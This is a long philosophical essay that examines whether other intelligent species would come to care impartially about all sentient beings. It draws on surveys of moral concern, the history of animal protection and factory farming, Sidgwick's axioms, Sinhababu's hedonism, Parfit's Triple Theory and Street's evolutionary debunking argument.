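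Six of the ten categories on the list were human, ranging from family to villains. Two were animals, and the other two were plants and the environment. Each category had three items, so someone who gave full concern to every human and none to anything else would score 54. Adding full concern for every animal would raise the score to 72. The average participant scored well below 54. If the scores followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 13.2, only about 2% of participants reached 72, and some of them may have done so with high ratings for plants or the environment and lower ratings for some humans or animals. Kirkland and colleagues analysed only the total scores, so their results don't show how much concern people had for animals.

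Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Students from the same country therefore differed almost as much, on average, as students from different continents. This suggests that, at least among students, national culture affects how widely people care much less than other factors do. People also widen their concern in different orders. Kirkland and colleagues cite research in which some people valued animals and ecosystems above human outsiders, while others did the reverse.

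Professional philosophers have thought about these questions more than most people, but they also disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of about 1,800 philosophers, 31% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. This is only a rough guide, because a consequentialist need not be an impartial welfarist, or vice versa. On the more relevant question of eating meat, about 48% thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 45% thought it wrong.

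### What people do to animals

Many countries have passed laws to protect animals. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell cite bans on blood sports, limits on experiments (including bans on research on great apes) and rules that reduce fear and pain during slaughter. Taxpayers fund the enforcement and gain nothing from it, so Buchanan and Powell conclude that many people now believe cruelty wrongs the animal itself.

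Over the same period, people began to harm far more animals. Forethought's essay on convergence points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. People kill some 200 million chickens a day, or nearly nine a year for each person alive.

Some of this is consistent with what people say they care about. Someone who places chickens on the fringes of moral concern might oppose torturing them for fun but still not pay twice as much for eggs. A little concern can produce laws against cruelty that serves little purpose, while leaving profitable cruelty legal. An alien who read only human philosophy and animal protection laws would greatly overestimate how much humans care about animals. We could likewise overestimate aliens' concern for other beings if we learned about their philosophy before their farming practices.

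### Safety and surplus

Buchanan and Powell try to explain why concern widens in some times and places and not in others. They regard modern concern for animals as an anomaly that natural selection alone does not explain. The evolutionary mechanisms behind cooperation don't account for it, since early humans who refused to exploit animals would have given up meat, skins and labour and lost out to groups that had no such scruples.

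The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that wider concern is advantageous in a connected world, partly because oppressed people now have better means of striking back. Buchanan and Powell reply that chickens cannot strike back, and that neglecting the world's poorest people mostly harms those people themselves.

In their own explanation, Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the defences of water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility similarly protects a group from raids and infection, but also deprives it of trade, marriages and alliances. People therefore develop it more strongly when they see signs of danger, such as disease, scarcity or hostile neighbours. Others can also convince them that outsiders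 are dangerous, even when this is false.

On this account, concern for outsiders becomes widespread and stable only where people are fairly safe and have plenty. It can shrink again if hardship returns, or if enough people believe it has. Safety and plenty are not enough by themselves. British campaigners against slavery also needed a literate public, printing presses and a government that responded to opinion. They sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions there, organised speaking tours by freed slaves and supplied clergy with ready-made sermons.

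Experiments with the ultimatum game offer some support. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Buchanan and Powell report that Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people in societies with developed markets tended to treat strangers more fairly than people in other societies did. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which are closely related, also differ in the expected direction. Chimpanzees compete for scattered food and often kill members of other groups, while bonobos have abundant food and are relatively peaceful towards outsiders. But treating strangers fairly or leaving them alone is far from caring about all sentient beings.

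The history of ideas fits the theory less well. The Indian ethic of non-harm is more than two thousand years older than modern prosperity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mohism as a "refugee ethic, born from hard times", and the movement flourished during centuries of war and died out after unification. Buchanan and Powell could answer that their theory is about when wide concern spreads through societies and shapes their institutions, not when someone first thinks of it. They also doubt that Asian vegetarians thought animals mattered in their own right, since many avoided meat to escape reincarnation. This doubt is reasonable for the Jain doctrine of karma, but much less so for Śāntideva, who wanted to save the animals too.

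Kirkland and colleagues' survey also gives the theory only mixed support. Students who trusted other people more had slightly wider circles of concern, roughly as the theory predicts. But a country's wealth, overall prosperity and homicide rate did not predict how widely its students cared. This isn't a strong test, because university students are probably safer than most people in poor countries. The analysis also included wealth, prosperity and democracy at the same time, and these tend to be correlated, so their effects are hard to separate with only 41 samples.

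Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht, argues that the theory concedes too much to those who think human nature limits moral progress. If people extend their concern widely only in favourable conditions, that concern will be missing where it is needed most. The theory still gives some reason to hope that other civilizations would have such concern, since any species that can cross interstellar space presumably has abundant resources.

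Humans can become less hostile when they are safe, because their ancestors sometimes gained from dealing with outsiders. A species whose groups had never traded or intermarried might lack this flexibility and stay hostile however rich it became. Wealth can also make cruelty easier and more common. The rich societies that passed the first animal protection laws also built the first factory farms.

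### Reasoning and the expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that concern began with kin and tribe and has spread outwards, largely because people who justify their conduct to others find it hard to explain why their own group should matter more. If he is right, wide concern should depend less on comfort and should appear in any species that argues about how to live.

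The Mohists are a good example for Singer because they lived in hard times and reached their position by arguing. To show that a custom can be wrong, they cited a country whose people were said to eat their firstborn sons and consider it proper. They asked how anyone could be sure that their own customs were better. They also pointed out that even people who reject inclusive care would rather entrust their families to someone who practises it. Campaigners against slavery and animal cruelty often argue similarly, by showing people that their sympathies are inconsistent.

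Factory farming is harder for Singer to explain, because it spread while schooling and literacy were rising, long after Bentham had published the argument against ignoring animals' suffering. Reasoning may have convinced many people without changing what they eat. Or it may work quickly only when people give up little by accepting the conclusion.

Some writers cite the decline of violence as evidence for the expanding circle. Kirkland and colleagues repeat Steven Pinker's estimate that the number of people dying by violence in Europe fell ten- to fifty-fold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. But better policing and more trade could make people less violent without making them care about strangers, let alone other animals.

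The two theories overlap, because Buchanan and Powell also think that people can examine and revise their moral rules if they feel safe enough. The theories differ mainly over what happens when conditions get worse. If reasoning sustains wide concern, people who have accepted a good argument should keep much of that concern through a famine or a war. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that racist behaviour increases during severe economic downturns and that distrust of outsiders grows in war zones, which favours their view. But some people could become more hostile while others keep their principles.

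### Why moral progress is weak evidence of convergence

Over the last few centuries, most countries have abolished slavery, many have given women equal rights, and even dictators now claim to run democracies. If some lasting cause is improving people's values, it might eventually lead humans, and perhaps other species, to care about all sentient beings. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a weak argument at best.

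One problem is that we judge past values by our own, which are the product of the changes we are judging. Any society whose values had drifted for centuries would see its history as progress. If people had grown steadily more devoted to their ancestors, for example, historians might describe a long struggle towards true piety. This problem is less serious if we only want to know which values people will come to hold, not whether they are right. But it can still lead us to pick out the changes that produced our values and overlook changes in other directions.

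MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples of changes that a utilitarian might regret. Prisons hold far more people than they used to, and families are much smaller. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, and on some versions of utilitarianism the additional happy lives would have been a great gain.

The spread of liberal values could also be a single, contingent event. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Many countries also did not reach these values independently. Some abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and when many countries adopt a value because one powerful country insists on it, that is closer to one origin than to many. Similarly, in the United States, the Mormon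 Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Economic conditions might explain the trend instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, which finds that people in industrial and then knowledge-based economies tend to move from traditional values towards self-expression. If egalitarian societies do better because they make good use of everyone's labour, other industrial civilizations might become egalitarian too. But the trend could stop once machines did all the work.

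Even a reliable cause of past progress might not help animals, because they can't protest, go on strike or argue for their own freedom as slaves, women and colonised peoples did. Buchanan and Powell find the animal welfare movement especially encouraging because outsiders started it without any pressure from the victims. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried about what outsiders will overlook. For example, people could design digital minds that never complain, and might then not notice if those minds had bad lives. Other civilizations would have the same difficulty with any creature that could not speak for itself.

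### Many cultures, one species

Humans have reached something close to impartial welfarism from different starting points. Jains started from karma, Śāntideva from the suffering of rebirth, and Bentham from pleasure and pain. But all of them were social animals who felt pain and had depended on their parents as infants. If concern for all sentient beings requires any of these traits, a species without them would never develop it, however many human cultures did.

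Studying many human cultures is like repeatedly rolling one die from a bag of unevenly weighted dice. Many rolls will show precisely how that die is weighted, but they reveal little about the others. Suppose that each intelligent species has its own probability that a given culture will develop concern for all sentient beings, and that these probabilities average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between species. If an observer guessed the average from whether one culture of one species had developed this concern, the typical error would be 50 points. Looking at 100 independent cultures of the same species would reduce the error only to about 30 points, and looking at a million would hardly reduce it further. (For *n* cultures of one species, the typical error is √(0.3² + 0.16/*n*), where 0.16 is the average variance among cultures of the same species.) Looking at one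 culture from each of 100 different species would reduce the error to 5 points.

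## Whether reasoning leads to impartial concern for welfare

Human values are weak evidence of what other species would value, because we are only one species. Arguments might be better evidence, since a sound argument is sound for anyone. The proof that there is no largest prime number, for example, is valid on any planet. If reasoning could similarly establish that everyone's happiness and suffering matter equally, other civilizations could reach that conclusion whatever their biology or history.

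Moral realists who expect this to happen need four claims:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. These truths are welfarist and impartial.
3. Intelligent minds can find them.
4. Finding them changes what those minds pursue.

This argument is at most as strong as its weakest claim. The fourth claim is about motivation and depends on how intelligence relates to goals. The first three are claims in moral philosophy, and two well-developed arguments for them seem not to rely on anything unique to humans.

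### The point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick searched ordinary morality for principles that still seem self-evident after careful thought. Most candidates failed. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, concluded that even "I ought to keep my promises" needs some further justification. Other candidates were certain but empty, such as the advice to do what is reasonable. Three principles survived:

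- **Justice.** If it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. There must be some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances.
- **Prudence.** The mere fact that an experience comes later is no reason to care about it less.
- **Benevolence.** Each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

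Sidgwick's argument for the third principle, benevolence, starts from the idea that a person's good over a lifetime is a whole made up of the goods of different moments. We can form the idea of universal good in the same way, by adding together the goods of all humans and other sentient beings. Since the parts of this whole are alike, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not just at one part of it. Benevolence follows from these last two claims, which he found as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

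Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by the sum *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …, where each *g* is one individual's good and each *w* is the weight the agent gives that individual. Sidgwick's axiom makes all the weights equal. An egoist gives zero weight to everyone but itself, and a being whose feelings obeyed Hamilton's rule would weight others by how closely they are related to it.

An alien could follow this reasoning if it could think about its own good over time, recognise that others have a good too, and compare the two. Any species that can plan a voyage between stars can probably do all of that. Immanuel Kant's argument for benevolence would carry over less easily. He argued that nobody could will a world in which people never help each other, because everyone sometimes needs help. Sidgwick replied that a strong man might calculate that he would gain more if everyone looked after themselves.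 A nearly invulnerable alien could make the same calculation with more confidence.

But following an argument is not the same as accepting it. Sidgwick also thought it reasonable for people to pursue their own greatest happiness, and never found a way to show that benevolence should win when the two conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to settle this conflict in favour of impartiality. They argue that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, which is a reason to distrust that preference, but does not explain belief in universal benevolence. (Others, including Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, think benevolence is open to the same treatment.)

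If natural selection didn't directly favour this belief, it must have come from somewhere else. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2025) explains de Lazari-Radek and Singer's answer in a later paper with the same title as theirs. On this account, the ability to reason clearly helps creatures survive, and once they have it, they can also grasp truths that don't help them survive, such as truths about prime numbers. If reason alone can establish benevolence, rational beings should tend to converge on it, other things being equal. De Lazari-Radek and Singer see signs of this convergence in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, where leading thinkers taught something like benevolence.

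Crisp is not persuaded by these examples, because most of these traditions base morality on social roles or on returning favours rather than on counting everyone equally. An egoist could also point out that the same traditions allow or even require some self-love. He is also surprised that Sidgwick so confidently denies it is self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. If humans can't agree on what is self-evident, we should be cautious about assuming that aliens would find self-evident what Sidgwick did.

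### From "bad for me" to "bad"

An egoist can accept that pain is bad for whoever feels it and still see no reason to relieve anyone else's. Losing at chess is likewise bad for whoever loses, but we don't conclude that each loss makes the world worse. Pain can be bad for me and bad for you without being bad overall, unless my pain and yours count on a common scale.

Sidgwick's principle of justice doesn't supply that scale. The rule "everyone should look after their own species" treats like cases alike, so an alien who lived by it could agree that humans should look after humans and still consistently refuse to help us. Sidgwick accepted that the principle gives incomplete guidance and mainly puts the burden of proof on people who treat others in a way they would complain about if it were done to them.

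The comparison with prudence also doesn't settle whether reasoning leads to impartial concern. A person who suffers at the dentist benefits later, but may get nothing back for suffering on a stranger's behalf. A creature could therefore care equally about every moment of its own life and not at all about anyone else's.

Crisp used to think that egoism was about as reasonable as benevolence but now has doubts, partly because of a thought experiment about two distant planets. On one, rational beings are willing to sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish and will give up their own good for others without caring whose good it is. Crisp doubts the first group's rationality more. This suggests that unselfishness can be rational, but neither group consists of ordinary egoists, so the example doesn't show that egoism is a mistake.

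A rule against wasting value also doesn't determine how much weight to give different individuals. Suppose that aliens could spare a human 10 units of pain by letting one of their own citizens suffer 1 unit. If they weigh both equally, helping is a net gain of 9, so they would think that refusing wasted value. If they give humans a hundredth of the weight, the human's 10 units count as only 0.1, less than their citizen's 1, so they would think that helping wasted value.

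Crisp's other reason for doubting egoism resembles the Buddhist argument that nobody has a lasting self. Without such a self, it is harder to say what an egoist is trying to benefit, but we can still say that the world is better with more well-being in it. Aliens who could merge their minds, or split into several people and later recombine, might therefore find impartiality more natural than we do, while those with a single unbroken memory lasting a million years might find egoism more natural.

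In *The point of view of the universe*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2009) objects that judging from that point of view requires people to separate their theory from the attachments and habits of character that make them moral agents at all. No parent lives from that point of view, and an alien might not either. This is more damaging to the hope that creatures would live by the axiom than to the axiom itself, because being hard to live by doesn't make the axiom false, just as being hard to picture doesn't make four-dimensional geometry false.

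### What introspection is supposed to show

Sidgwick's axiom concerns how to weigh different individuals' good, and he had to argue separately that this good is happiness. Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, starts from the feeling of pleasure instead. The argument of Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, runs roughly as follows:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
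2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so they are often mistaken about them.
3. When mistakes about a subject are widespread, we should keep only those beliefs about it that come from a reliable process.
4. The usual sources of moral belief, such as intuition and emotion, are unreliable, because they produced the mistakes.
5. Introspection, in the sense of attending to what an experience is like, is reliable, and it reveals that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad.
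6. So we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from this, and doubt all other moral claims.

Sinhababu illustrates how deep moral disagreement can go with a scene from the *Odyssey* in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. No one in the poem thinks their deaths worth avenging, and the killing is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu also cites slavery, the burning of widows, and the many societies that thought genocide was right. Sinhababu thinks we should assume that our own moral beliefs also contain many errors, just as people who have never seen their own appendix assume they have one because other people do.

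The fifth step compares pleasure with colour. People looking at a lemon can attend to their experience and notice that it is bright, just as people enjoying a meal can notice that their experience feels good. In a later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on Earth, so it was reasonable to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Similarly, introspection is accurate about whether a sound seems loud, so it is reasonable to trust it about whether pleasure is good.

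Sinhababu's argument also gives me a reason to think that your pain is bad, not just mine. I can't inspect your experiences, but if one of them is exactly like mine, it must have the same intrinsic features, so if mine is bright or bad, yours is too. The same would be true of an identical experience next year or on another planet. This works if badness is a feature of the pain itself, like brightness, but fails if it is a relation between the pain and the creature that has it, like the badness of losing at chess.

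An alien that felt nothing could not use this argument itself, because it would have no pleasure to examine. It would have to rely on our reports for the most important step.

An alien species might also lack the history of disagreement that the argument requires. If its members had always agreed that honour matters most, they might discover by introspection that pleasure is good and still be just as sure about honour. Sinhababu points out that people can agree for bad reasons, as when parents everywhere teach their children to look after them in old age because it suits the parents. But he prefers to explain agreement this way because people have so often been wrong about other moral questions, and these aliens would have no such record. They might get the evidence they lacked only by meeting another civilization, such as ours, that disagreed with them about honour.

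The first step assumes moral realism instead of supporting it. If moral statements only express feelings, or describe what a culture accepts, two people can disagree about genocide without either having a false belief. Sinhababu acknowledges this and sets such views aside. The philosopher John Mackie used moral disagreement as evidence against realism. He thought different moral codes were easier to explain as products of different ways of life than as poor perceptions of real values. Disagreement can therefore weaken the first link of the realist chain as well as the third.

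### Goodness or only liking

When people burn their hands, they notice a sensation and a strong wish for it to stop. A mind that could detect only its own likes and dislikes would report that the burn was bad just as confidently as one that could detect real badness. So our confidence that the burn was bad doesn't show which kind of mind we have.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes on philosophy and AI, develops this kind of worry in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. Defenders of the introspective argument often compare the goodness of pleasure to the redness of an experience of red. A tomato can look red without being red, but an experience of red can't merely seem red, because how it seems is all there is to it. They think we experience the goodness of pleasure just as directly. Carlsmith replies that if goodness is something beyond pleasure and outside the natural world, experiencing pleasure doesn't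 acquaint us with it.

Sinhababu avoids this problem by holding that goodness turns out to be pleasure, much as water turned out to be H₂O. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further in her *Precis of The Feeling of Value*. She argues that we observe basic moral facts all the time in the goodness and badness of our own experiences, and that we get the idea of goodness from these observations.

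An alien might agree completely about what pleasure is like and still ask why anyone should promote it in others. Sinhababu tries to answer this in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* by arguing that moral feelings are like pictures, which are accurate when they resemble their subjects. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when it is about pleasure, and horror is unpleasant, so it is accurate when it is about suffering. On this view, the same is true for every possible creature with such feelings. If aliens saw lemons as purple, we would have no real disagreement with them about lemons. But if they were delighted by a famine, their delight would be inaccurate because it is pleasant and the suffering it is about is not.

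The argument's weak point is its claim that moral feelings represent the world by resembling it, as pictures do. A fire alarm can signal fire without being hot, and fear can accurately represent danger without resembling it. An alien could likewise regard its horror as a warning of threats to its own group. Sinhababu objects that on such accounts, the same feeling would be accurate about different things in different creatures, so there would be no universal moral truth. But that is a reason to reject these accounts only if one already believes that there is such a truth.

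People also disagree about what introspection reveals. Sinhababu can explain why some people think sexual pleasure is bad, since guilt or disgust may keep them from noticing its goodness. This explanation works less well for philosophers who enjoy their pleasures without guilt, examine them carefully and find only that they like them. By Sinhababu's own standard, widespread disagreement would be a reason to doubt that introspection is reliable about goodness, even if it is reliable about brightness and loudness.

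### Why the truth would be about welfare

Impartiality by itself is compatible with almost any view of what is good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that universal benevolence doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of, and Kahane (2014) stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality* that it gives no guidance without a theory of well-being. Aliens who thought a good life meant having as many descendants as possible could accept Sidgwick's axiom and impartially promote everyone's fertility, even if this made everyone miserable.

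Sidgwick gave several reasons for thinking that the good is happiness. The good can't consist only of virtue, because virtue largely means promoting or fairly distributing what is good, so the definition would be circular. Good character doesn't seem valuable in itself either, because a character trait is a tendency to act and feel in certain ways, and it matters because of those acts and feelings. Sidgwick also argued that things such as knowledge and beauty have no ultimate value apart from the conscious experiences that go with them, and he appealed to his readers' considered judgement and to the ordinary judgements of mankind to support this. An alien could examine the circularity argument for itself, but it would have no reason to defer to ordinary human judgements.

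Kant also wanted a morality that applied to every rational being, not only humans. But he held that rational nature is what matters in itself. If he was right, a machine that reasons but feels nothing would matter for its own sake, and a lamb might not. Sidgwick counted Kant as a partial ally because Kant held that we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, but Sidgwick found the reasoning puzzling. If people matter because they are rational, it isn't clear why we should help them satisfy wishes that have nothing to do with reason.

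Perfectionists hold that the good consists of developing abilities such as understanding or artistic skill to a high level. A perfectionist civilization might prefer a few thousand brilliant composers to a billion contented people who never accomplished much. It could be impartial about who the composers were and still have no interest in the welfare of animals that will never develop such abilities.

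The twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross thought that there were several basic duties, including keeping promises and benefiting others, and no formula for ranking them. In a passage quoted by Crisp (2016) in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, the political philosopher John Rawls found nothing inherently irrational in views of this kind, on which the moral facts are too complex to fit under one principle. If such a view were true, it would be less of a threat to convergence on impartial welfarism, which allows a civilization to value other things too.

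One of Crisp's examples makes the weaker claim more plausible. Two acts would cause the same injustice, and the only important difference between them is that one would produce more happiness. It is hard to see any reason to choose the other act. Even people who think that justice usually outweighs happiness can agree that happiness counts for something. The second link is therefore much easier to defend if it requires only that happiness be one of the things that matter, though the example doesn't show that everyone's happiness must count equally.

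The moral truth could also be something that no human has thought of. Crisp estimates that morality began to emerge about 250,000 years ago and dates utilitarianism to the end of the seventeenth century, so utilitarianism has existed for little more than a thousandth of morality's history. It would be surprising if people had already thought of every serious candidate. Sinhababu expects the moral truth, whatever it is, to feel wrong to most humans, because our moral feelings have so often misled us. This helps defend hedonism against the objection that it is counterintuitive, but it would equally help defend many other counterintuitive theories, including ones that aliens might discover first.

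### Parfit's hope that the main theories agree

Perhaps the rival theories are closer together than they seem. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three of them support the same principles, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. According to his Triple Theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that meet three conditions:

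- Things would go best if everyone accepted them (rule consequentialism).
- Everyone could rationally choose that everyone accept them (a revised version of Kant's theory).
- Nobody could reasonably reject them (the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon).

Parfit reached this result by starting from the Kantian condition. He argued that everyone has an impartial reason to want things to go well, and that this reason is strong enough that even people who would do better under other principles could rationally choose the best ones. He also argued that these are the only principles that everyone could rationally choose. So the Kantian should accept the consequentialist's principles, which Parfit thought nobody could reasonably reject.

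The three theories are not very independent, because they come from philosophers who read and answered each other, and Parfit revised them before comparing them. Their agreement on the same principles is therefore weaker evidence of a truth that minds elsewhere could also find than agreement between independent theories would be. An alien might also reject Parfit's claim that everyone has impartial reasons, as an egoist would, and the agreement between the theories doesn't provide an argument for that claim.

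Some utilitarians don't accept the agreement either. *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's later book, notes that Parfit's account leaves out act utilitarianism, which they and Sidgwick defend. An act utilitarian judges each act by its own results, and so would have to approve of a surgeon secretly killing one patient and using the organs to save five others if the results really were better. A rule consequentialist could object that people would be worse off if everyone accepted a principle that allowed this.

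People who agreed on principles could also still disagree about what makes things go well. A hedonist and a perfectionist could both accept the Triple Theory and want very different futures. Chickens can't choose or reject principles, so the theory protects them only if those who can choose already count chickens' welfare as part of what makes things go well.

Philosophers have not yet converged as Parfit hoped. Crisp thinks agreement between the main moral theories looks as distant now as it did a century ago. He argues that philosophers who disagree with others as capable as themselves should suspend judgement, and suggests they stop debating which theory is right for now and study where moral disagreement comes from. This counts against the third link, but a century is a short time. Sinhababu points out that people in the twelfth century would have been wise to stay agnostic about the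 origin of the universe, and that astronomers later found reliable ways to study it. If there are moral truths, a civilization a million years older than ours might have found reliable ways to study them too.

### Convergence without moral truth

Anti-realists reject the first link, but they can still expect some civilizations to reach similar values. For example, people, bears and ants all like sugar because they can use it for energy, and this explanation doesn't require an objective truth about deliciousness. Cats can't taste sweetness, probably because their ancestors ate almost nothing but meat, but that doesn't mean they are missing a fact about what is delicious.

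Moral reflection could work similarly. Many species may start out disliking their own pain, caring about a few others and wanting reasons for the exceptions they make. A villager might widen her concern because she can't defend ignoring the child across the river. She can do this without a moral truth to guide her, as long as she already cares about somebody and the inconsistency bothers her. If natural selection often produces creatures like her, many civilizations could arrive at something close to impartial welfarism because they started with similar motives.

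*Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay by a self-described moral anti-realist, is less optimistic. It denies that anything in the universe would motivate every intelligent being on reflection. The author uses "good" to mean several things, probably including friendship, beauty, justice and the elimination of suffering, and admits that this list reflects having a human brain. Someone born a sadist would value causing pain, and the author would oppose them without claiming that they had made an error. Yet the author also thinks that our ancestors, as far back as the ice ages, would have agreed that a future without friendship or compassion would be bad. We would expect such agreement if shared biology keeps human values similar.

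A small difference in motivation might be enough to keep a mind from converging on impartial concern. Sadists feel their own pain as we do and may reason just as well, but a single unusual drive can lead them to very different values. For anti-realists, how much civilizations converge therefore depends on how often evolution produces the right mix of feelings, since good arguments can't replace a missing one.

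Realists and anti-realists should make different predictions about minds whose starting points are very different from ours. One example would be an intelligent species whose members abandon their eggs, live alone and have never loved anyone. If Sidgwick was right, its philosophers could still discover that everyone's good matters equally, just as its mathematicians could discover prime numbers. If convergence depends on similar starting points, they might settle on a consistent egoism and never find anything wrong with it. Both sides could expect a species that raises its young and argues about fairness to become more impartial, so agreement between humans and such a species wouldn't show which side was right.

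## Whether evolution undermines the case for a shared moral truth

Studying an intelligent species that evolved very differently from us would help show whether there is a moral truth that any such species could discover. Charles Darwin imagined one in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans. It would feel bad when it remembered putting a brief urge, such as hunger, ahead of its companions. But Darwin did not expect every conscience to approve of the same things. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

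Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* quotes the writer Frances Cobbe, who was appalled and complained that Darwin had reduced conscience to a "provincial prejudice" of one little world, which better-informed people on Mars would smile at. Sidgwick was calmer, and felt sure that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls. But he also thought human sympathy might one day extend to all sentient beings, so he didn't believe instincts fix a species' morality forever.

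The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse discussed the morality of extraterrestrials in his 1985 essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* He doubted that there is any moral truth for them to share with us. In Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, he said that morality is an invention "of the genes rather than of humans". In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson criticised philosophers for treating moral premises like mathematical propositions that have nothing to do with human evolution. If Ruse is right, rape is wrong on Andromeda only in the sense that Andromedans have evolved to condemn it. An impartial welfarist would instead ask whether the victims suffer, and the answer doesn't depend on what Andromedans condemn.

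An evolutionary explanation of a belief doesn't by itself show that the belief is false or unjustified, since evolution also explains our beliefs about cliffs. Sidgwick similarly argued that all our beliefs have causes, so we have no reason to single out moral ones for distrust. A sceptic therefore has to show that evolution's influence undermines moral beliefs more than it undermines beliefs about cliffs.

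### Street's dilemma

An evolutionary debunking argument tries to show that evolution explains our moral beliefs in a way that gives us no reason to think them true. The philosopher Sharon Street gave the best-known version. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value.
2. Moral realists must hold either that this influence has no relation to the moral truth, or that it has some relation.
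3. If it has none, our moral beliefs could be mostly true only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it has some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths.
5. But science has a better explanation, which is that certain values made our ancestors behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not those values were correct.
6. So realists must accept either that most of our moral beliefs are probably false or that a poor scientific explanation is correct.

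Street concludes that we should give up realism. She admits that the argument depends on evolutionary speculation, but thinks the outlines are fairly certain. In nearly every culture, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks we should punish altruists or harm people who have helped us, though both are possible views. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Selection acted on simple urges, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than on full moral beliefs, which people probably don't inherit. In humans, these urges shaped the beliefs that came with language.

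Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Street argues that we can't count on reasoning to correct our values, because we can test a value only against our other values and the facts. If most of our values are mistaken, we would be testing each one largely against other mistaken values.

For the fifth step, suppose that one animal fails to notice a fire and burns. Selection favours noticing fires because of such harm. Now suppose that another animal fails to notice that it ought to care for its young, and they die of neglect. They would have died even if there were no moral truth about parental duty, so the supposed truth adds nothing to the explanation. It also can't explain why people so readily treat outsiders worse, if that tendency is a moral error.

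Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the fourth step's account are flawed and that selection may have tracked moral truth. Even if this worked for humans, it would be hard to extend to every species. Selection favors male lions that kill cubs that aren't theirs, but it would select against human fathers who killed their own children. A realist could answer that what is right depends on circumstances, as the right dose of a medicine does. But if selection tracks moral truth in every species, almost anything that helps a species reproduce would seem right for that species, which would be an odd basis for impartial welfarism.

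### What the dilemma implies about other species

Street imagines humans evolving more like social insects, with an overwhelming urge to serve the community and little interest in their own survival. She expects that their considered moral beliefs would differ from ours accordingly. If moral realism is true but the moral truth does not influence natural selection, nothing leads separately evolving species toward that truth.

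Some species could still end up with similar values. If several evolved to raise helpless young and trade favours, they would probably all value parental care and gratitude. Street's argument is compatible with this. The species would agree because similar pressures shaped them, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they had found a moral truth, and it might not extend to species with other histories.

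On Street's own anti-realist view, nothing was valuable before living things began to value it. What a creature has reason to do depends on which of its values would survive scrutiny in light of its other values. So a person who despises outsiders can be mistaken if that attitude conflicts with things they care about more. But two species with different values could both reason perfectly, disagree about how to treat a stranger, and each be right by its own standards.

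Some realists identify goodness with an ordinary natural fact, as Sinhababu does with pleasure, and it is easy to see why animals evolved to notice pleasure. Street replies that the same problem arises for the identification itself. Suppose we say that goodness is pleasure and a hive species says it is the growth of the colony. Either "good" means different things in the two languages and neither species is wrong, or one of them is wrong and we need a reason to think that evolution led us, rather than them, to the correct identification.

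Street adds that the dilemma arises for any strong influence on our values that we can explain without mentioning moral truth, not just evolution. If engineers gave a civilization of machines its values, their choices would presumably be such an influence.

### Exempting benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that Street's argument undermines many moral beliefs. They exempt universal benevolence because they think people reached it through a general ability to reason, not because selection favoured it.

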